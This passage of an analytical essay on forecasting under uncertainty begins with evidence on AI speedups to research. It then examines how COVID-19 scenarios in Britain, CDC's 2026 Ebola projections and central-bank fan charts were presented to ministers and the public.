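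rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

then tripling it with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12, which fits, but self-reports are poor evidence. METR (May 2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated estimates of how much AI helps them.

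Experiments can give better evidence of how much AI speeds up research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up an AI training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because every participant gets an AI, the design should also deter fewer of the developers who refuse to work without one. But the pilot compares two AIs on one well-defined task, and the speedup on the whole job could be much smaller. A version with varied tasks and some participants working without AI would come closer to testing Cotra's factor of ten.

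Research also involves deciding what to try. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and that none met its standard for an employee, including the two that top its capabilities index. These results are compatible with an acceleration of 1.7, because AI could speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments that people choose. They are harder to reconcile with a forecast that AI will replace researchers altogether within a year. If that forecast is right, scores on such tasks should rise steeply in the first half of 2027.

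Cotra's argument about ideas also yields a testable prediction. If AI is keeping progress at double speed, its help to researchers must keep growing to maintain that speed. If repeated experiments show that the help is levelling off while progress stays twice as fast for another year, something other than AI is probably sustaining the faster pace. If progress falls back to its old rate while the help keeps growing, the jump may have come from a one-off improvement in training.

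Forecasters would need to write such predictions down beforehand, because they can usually adjust a model with 33 parameters to fit a surprise afterwards. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for naming a date but similarly argues that it should also have predicted what people would see before then. Lifland and colleagues could do this now by publishing the AI-driven acceleration that their filtered runs imply for May 2027 and the range of values that would lead them to abandon the model.

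## Reporting uncertainty to governments and the public

Ministers and the public usually see a model's results as a line on a chart or a number in a headline, often without the assumptions behind them. This happened in Britain in October 2020, when a chart showed one curve passing 4,000 deaths a day, and again in June 2026, when news organisations reported CDC's Ebola projections. Even if modellers state every assumption, readers can misunderstand the results when charts and news reports leave those assumptions out.

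### Worst cases, scenarios and forecasts

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to know how many COVID-19 patients it will have on 1 January. A forecaster who allows for all known uncertainty might predict 5,000, with a 90% prediction interval from 2,000 to 12,000. A scenario projection might give 8,000 patients if schools stay open and nobody becomes more careful. A *reasonable worst case* is a bad outcome that is plausible enough to prepare for, perhaps 12,000 patients. These numbers are compatible because only the first is a prediction of what will happen, while the second depends on the scenario's assumptions and the third is a level to prepare for.

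Planners use the worst case to decide how many beds they might need. If they set it at the top of a well-calibrated 90% interval, the actual number should exceed it one time in 20. Even across ten independent worst cases set this way, there is about a 60% chance that none would be exceeded, so a worst case that doesn't happen is little evidence of bad modelling. But without a stated probability, nobody can check whether planners set the worst case too high.

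A worst case is usually a scenario that includes assumptions about policy. In one British planning scenario for the winter of 2020–21, infections quadrupled in November, and the government then halved people's contacts outside the home while keeping schools open.

British modellers advised the government through SPI-M-O, a group that reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). They used "projection" for an extension of current trends over a few weeks, and "scenario" for a longer look ahead under listed assumptions. An official account of their work, *Chapter 5* (2023), acknowledges that people often mistook the scenarios for predictions.

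### The chart of 31 October 2020

On 31 October 2020, Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced a second lockdown for England. His chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, presented data on television before he spoke. One chart in the UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference* (2020) showed four modelling groups' curves of daily deaths. The highest, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, passed 4,000 deaths a day. A label in capitals described the curves as scenarios and "not predictions or forecasts". Johnson then said that no responsible prime minister could "ignore the message of those figures", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020). He was referring to the slides as a whole, so viewers could not tell how much the 4,000 figure had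 influenced him.

The assumptions appear in SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020). The groups had run their models between 9 and 19 October to prepare for a new reasonable worst case. They assumed a reproduction number of 1.3 to 1.5, about 10% more transmission in winter, and no measures beyond those of early October. That last assumption was already false when viewers saw the chart, because England had introduced tiers of local restrictions on 14 October. In its summary, SPI-M-O put the peak at about 2,000 deaths a day in December, half the figure that caused the alarm. It recommended using its six-week projections instead for the near future.

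The highest curve implied 1,000 deaths a day by the end of October, about four times the actual average, according to the BBC's *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown* (2020). The modellers had already produced a lower estimate, but the briefing did not use it.

Vallance and Whitty defended the briefing three days later in evidence published as the Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020). Vallance called the highest curve an outlier, regretted any confusion, and said he had wanted the public to see what the advisers had seen. That is a good reason to publish the chart. The BBC understood that the two advisers had used it in the meetings where ministers decided on the lockdown, so leaving it out would have hidden part of the evidence. But the advisers could have plotted recorded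 deaths on the same axes to show viewers which curves were already too high.

The case for acting did not depend on the figure of 4,000 deaths a day. Whitty told the committee that much of his advice came from what he could already observe. English hospitals had 536 COVID-19 patients on 7 September, more than 2,500 at the beginning of October and more than 10,000 on 3 November. From the beginning of October to 3 November, the number doubled about every 16 or 17 days. If deaths had doubled every 17 days from 250 a day, they would have reached 1,000 a day in early December, and 4,000 in early January if nobody had reacted in the meantime. The first two doublings were enough to justify concern, but the chart drew attention to the next two, which were much less certain.

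The six-week projections on the next slides were more reliable but also easy to misread. Jeremy Hunt, who chaired the Commons health committee, pointed out that one slide showed deaths at two to four times the spring peak, while the next showed hospital admissions rising by only about 25%. Vallance explained that the slides covered different periods. The government also had to correct an error in the projected ranges, which cut the top of the range for deaths from 1,500 a day to just under 1,000, according to City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown*.

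The corrected bands still needed an explanation because SPI-M-O drew interquartile ranges, which cover only the middle half of the probability. For a normal distribution, a 90% band would be 2.4 times as wide. A viewer who thinks the shaded area covers every possible outcome will conclude that a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong half the time.

Vallance also recalled a warning from September that cases might reach 50,000 a day. He said that this too had been a scenario, not a prediction, but that case numbers had turned out very close to it. Advisers who take credit for accurate scenarios should also accept lower scores for inaccurate ones. It is fairer to check whether the assumptions held before scoring a scenario, as evaluators of the American scenario hub did.

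### The regulator's response

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the United Kingdom, noted in *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* (5 November 2020) that the government had released the sources for the slides three days after the briefing. Johnson had also referred to the reasonable worst case, whose data and assumptions the government had not openly shared. The regulator's head, Ed Humpherson, wrote to Vallance that when officials refer to a model in public, they should publish its outputs, methods and key assumptions at the same time (Humpherson, 2020).

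Any journalist who had the assumptions on 31 October could have noticed that the tiers were missing. The rule wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because a correct technical note does less than the caption for someone who sees a chart on television for half a minute. On 4 November the UK government (2020) presented the winter scenarios again, this time warning that deaths could exceed April's peak if it did not act. The new caption kept the condition and the direction but dropped the precise number, which is about as much as four disagreeing curves could support.

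Whitty pointed out that planners write worst-case scenarios in order to prevent them, but people may mistake published ones for predictions. However, the government's reasonable worst case had already leaked to newspapers, and a leaked number comes with even less explanation than a published one.

### Omicron and the choice of scenarios

In December 2021 the main unknown was how severe the new Omicron variant would be. Early reports from South Africa suggested it was milder. *Chapter 5* explains that British scientists could not tell whether this would hold in the United Kingdom, whose population was older and had a different history of infection and vaccination.

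Deaths equal infections multiplied by the fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, so the uncertainties in the two also multiply. If the highest plausible number of infections is three times the lowest, and the highest plausible fatality ratio is four times the lowest, the worst case has 12 times as many deaths as the best. Modellers who use only the highest fatality ratio show just a threefold range, from 4 to 12 times the deaths in the best case.

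The choice of scenarios caused a public dispute that month. On Twitter, a journalist asked Graham Medley, SPI-M-O's co-chair, why the scenarios left out a milder variant. Medley replied that decision-makers are generally interested in situations that require a decision. Choosing scenarios because they would require action is sensible for contingency planning, but a minister can't use those scenarios to judge how likely it is that action will be needed. England did not lock down again, and deaths stayed far below the most pessimistic scenarios.

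Despite that outcome, governments needed the severe scenarios to prepare. They also needed a mild one beside them to judge whether to impose restrictions immediately. Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, thought that a variant as severe as earlier ones would have been disastrous, and criticised the four UK governments for having no detailed plans for one (Hallett, in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*).

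### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) found that some of the problems began with the questions the government asked. Vallance told the Inquiry that the government often wanted more detail than the evidence could support, and that requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed SPI-M-O. Modellers also did not know what the government was trying to achieve. John Edmunds of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine said that they were slow to model lockdowns in early March 2020 because they did not know whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. The scenarios shown to ministers therefore reflected modellers' guesses about which policies the government would consider.

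The Inquiry found that SAGE's minutes only occasionally graded statements by how certain the scientists were. Whitty said SAGE should have done this consistently from the beginning. The minutes also gave a consensus view and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, thought that this gave ministers too few options. Whitty answered that he and Vallance described the range of opinion in person, though that helped only those present.

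Medley estimated that reaching a consensus took at most two days, and the Inquiry considered the delay worthwhile. That is probably right for most of the pandemic, but in early March 2020 infections may have been doubling every three days, which means growing by nearly 60% in two days. Recording a dissenting view in one sentence would have been quicker than resolving the disagreement.

The Inquiry's hearings also revealed a case where the label "worst case" made a danger look less likely than experts thought. Oliver, reporting for openDemocracy on Medley's evidence, writes that by late February 2020 Medley's group was clear that the epidemic would overwhelm the National Health Service, though it needed clinical advice on how badly. The minutes of SAGE's meeting on 25 February recorded only a need for reasonable worst-case planning. A minister who read them could have mistaken what the modellers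 expected for a remote possibility. The public made the opposite mistake in October. A rough probability beside each number would have helped in both cases.

The Inquiry then made a similar mistake itself by presenting an estimate as a fact, though only in its executive summary. The summary stated that modelling "has established" that a lockdown a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The body of the report said that modellers "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" done so, and Hallett's statement used "the evidence suggests". No one can observe how many people would have died after an earlier lockdown, just as no one could observe the uncontrolled epidemic that Imperial modelled.

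The regulator objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026) and also warned that the summary might mislead readers about what the 23,000 was being compared with. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive. He added that the academic paper behind the figure had not made clear that it accounted for the voluntary restrictions in the week before the actual lockdown. Connah maintained that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence and not on one model, which is a reasonable defence of the finding but not of the 23,000 figure.

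### Three reports of the same Ebola projections

On 5 June 2026, CDC published projections for the Ebola outbreak in central Africa that depended on how many patients health workers isolated. Three news organizations reported the projections that day: the Associated Press in *Ebola outbreak in Central Africa could reach 20K cases* (2026), which appeared on ABC's website; ABC News in its own story, *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases in 3 months* (2026); and NPR in *Ebola outbreak could rival the worst on record unless world acts* (2026).

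| | Size of the outbreak | Condition | Chance | Mentions a result under 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | "from 10,000 cases to more than 20,000" | 20%, 50% or 70% of patients isolated | "most simulations" for the high figure | No |
| ABC | More than 20,000 | "Without urgent action" | "strong likelihood" | No |
| NPR | "upwards of 20,000 cases" | 20% or 70% isolated | 94% for the low figure, none for the high one | Yes |

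AP wrongly gave 10,000 cases as the lower end of its range, when that was the upper limit of CDC's lowest category. In the scenario where health workers isolated 70% of patients and 50 people had died by 24 May, 94% of CDC's simulation runs had fewer than 10,000 cases. AP's readers would have thought that 10,000 cases was the best possible outcome.

AP conveyed doubt about the model best. It explained that the model assumed 50 deaths and that a higher number would make the outcome worse. It also noted that CDC's worst case in 2014 had been more than 50 times too high, and quoted Jennifer Nuzzo of Brown University, who "wouldn't read too much into the specific numbers". NPR explained the conditions best, while ABC gave neither a percentage nor any indication of how much isolation could achieve.

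Some of the simplification began at CDC. Jason Asher, from its forecasting centre, told reporters that more than 20,000 cases "are projected" if only 20% of patients enter isolation. In the paper by Mooring and colleagues, 35% of runs with that level of isolation stayed below 20,000 cases. The abstract gives the 65% chance of exceeding 20,000 but doesn't repeat that this estimate assumes 50 deaths. With 100 deaths, the chance was 76%.

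The reporters had a good reason to lead with the high figure. Satish Pillai, who managed CDC's Ebola response, said that actual isolation seemed to be near the low end of the scenarios. But ABC's "strong likelihood" then depends on his judgement as well as on the model. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to isolation of 20%, a 30% chance to 50% and a 10% chance to 70%. With 50 deaths, the overall chance of at least 20,000 cases is

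0.6 × 65% + 0.3 × 17% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 44%

A result that is likely in the worst scenario can therefore have a probability below 50% overall. These percentages are also shares of simulated outbreaks. Treating them as probabilities for the real outbreak means staying in what Thompson and Smith call model-land, where simulations are assumed to be perfect.

### Fan charts and scenarios at central banks

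Central banks have looked for alternatives to single-number forecasts for decades. The Bank of England began publishing *fan charts* of inflation in 1996. Shaded bands, darkest in the middle, spread out from the latest data. Together they cover the range in which the Bank's policymakers think inflation has a 90% chance of falling. Because a fan chart is a series of prediction intervals, anyone can later check how often inflation fell within them.

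A fan chart shows a range for inflation but not why it might be high or low. If next year's band runs from 0.5% to 3.5%, the top might represent an energy shock, a fall in the currency or just the usual size of past errors, and each would call for a different response. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024, after inflation had risen far above the Bank's forecasts. He recommended dropping the fan charts and making more use of alternative scenarios.

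In April 2025, when American trade policy was changing from week to week, the Bank of Canada published two scenarios in place of its usual central forecast. In one, negotiations removed most of the new tariffs, and in the other, a long trade war pushed Canada into a recession. The Bank could not sensibly estimate how likely each scenario was, and a central forecast halfway between them would have matched neither.

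Scenarios without probabilities are hard to score, as the British charts were, and a business deciding this month whether to hire still has to guess which scenario is more likely. The American scenario hub's format, which attached a range to each scenario, is a useful compromise. An institution that doesn't want to publish exact weights could still say which scenario it thinks more likely and what news would change that judgment.

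### How readers respond to ranges and words

Officials often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in experiments published in *PNAS* in 2020. Participants read short, news-like texts about quantities such as unemployment. Each participant saw the number alone, with a range, or with a verbal statement that it was uncertain. In the last experiment, the texts appeared on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only a little. Verbal statements caused most of the fall, and numerical ranges had little effect.

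These experiments support printing the range, but the numbers they used described present or past facts, and readers might react differently to a forecast that threatens their job or their freedom to leave home. The experiments also measured reactions to a single text, whereas trust in a health agency depends partly on what happens later. A range may protect that trust when the outcome differs from the central estimate, but an experiment based on a single reading can't test this.

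Words alone are an unreliable way to communicate probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. David Budescu and co-authors showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. People tended to give answers closer to 50% than the definitions allow, even when they could look the definitions up. Their answers matched the definitions better when the sentences included the numbers beside the words, and the researchers found the same benefit in many countries.

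ABC reported a "strong likelihood" instead of giving the figure, which was 65% and applied only under the poorest isolation. That wording would be too strong by the IPCC's definition, under which 65% falls just short of "likely".

The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding separately from the probability of an outcome. In a new crisis, a forecaster can report a 65% chance and have little confidence in the model that produced it, so readers need to know both the probability and the forecaster's confidence in the model.

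### Whether admitting uncertainty delays action

The more serious worry is that ministers will use uncertainty as a reason to wait. Vallance told MPs that when advisers don't illustrate what may be coming, the tendency is to wait a few weeks and see, by which time another three or four weeks of cases are unavoidable. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that ministers in Northern Ireland sometimes looked to scientists for certainty, and that Scottish advisers thought it unhelpful to give ministers a wide range of conflicting views.

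Expressing a forecast range as a deadline can make the case for acting clearer. Suppose hospitals have 10,000 patients and room for 20,000 in total, patient numbers double every 12 to 30 days, and new restrictions take 21 days to affect admissions. At the fast end, hospitals fill up in 12 days, too soon for new restrictions alone to prevent it. At the slow end, they fill up in 30 days, so the government has nine days to decide. Waiting two weeks for better data would therefore be a mistake at any growth rate in the range.

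If the slow end were 90 days instead, the government could wait 69 days in the best case, and honest reporting might well delay a lockdown. Ministers would then have to weigh a real risk of overwhelmed hospitals against the harm of a lockdown that might prove unnecessary. An adviser who hides the slow end to get a quicker decision makes that choice for them. Hiding it also damages trust later, because people remember projections such as 4,000 deaths a day when they hear the next warning.

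The minutes from February 2020 contained no range or probability, only the words "reasonable worst-case", so the events of that month don't show that being open about uncertainty causes delay. Experiments on trust don't settle the question either, because their participants had nothing to decide. A more informative test would be to give officials in an emergency exercise the same projection with and without its range, and compare when they act.

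### A statement for the Ebola projections

CDC's results of June 2026 could have fitted into a statement short enough for a journalist to print in full:

> If health workers isolate 20% of people with symptoms, the model gives a 65% chance of at least 20,000 cases by 22 August and a 15% chance of fewer than 10,000. If they isolate 70%, the chance of fewer than 10,000 is 94%. They now seem to be isolating close to 20%. These figures assume that 50 people had died by 24 May. If 200 had died, there is a 42% chance of at least 10,000 cases even with 70% isolated. The figures leave out changes in people's behaviour and the possibility that the virus spreads as slowly as it did in 2012. We have low confidence in the case numbers because the data fit both a fast outbreak and a slow one. If we allow a one-in-four chance of a slow outbreak, the chance of at least 20,000 cases with 20% isolated falls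 from 65% to about 49%. We are highly confident that isolating more people would reduce the number of cases. We will withdraw these figures if genetic evidence dates the first infection to before December 2025, or if confirmed cases take more than 30 days to double while testing stays steady.

The one-in-four chance is made up for this example, and CDC's experts might have chosen a different figure. A slow outbreak would almost never reach 20,000 cases in three months, so the overall chance of reaching that number is about 0.75 × 65%, or 49%.

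The 30-day limit comes from the model. If each patient infects R others about 15 days later, cases double every

15 × ln 2 / ln R days

With 20% of patients isolated, R is about 0.8 × R0. A doubling time of 30 days then implies an R0 of about 1.8, lower than in nearly all of CDC's runs. Growth that slow would mean at least one of the model's assumptions was probably wrong.

Confirmed cases in the DRC rose from 363 on 2 June to 5,514 on 22 August, doubling about every 21 days, so the limit on doubling time would not have led CDC to withdraw the figures. But testing was expanding over the same months, so the genetic date would have been the better check.
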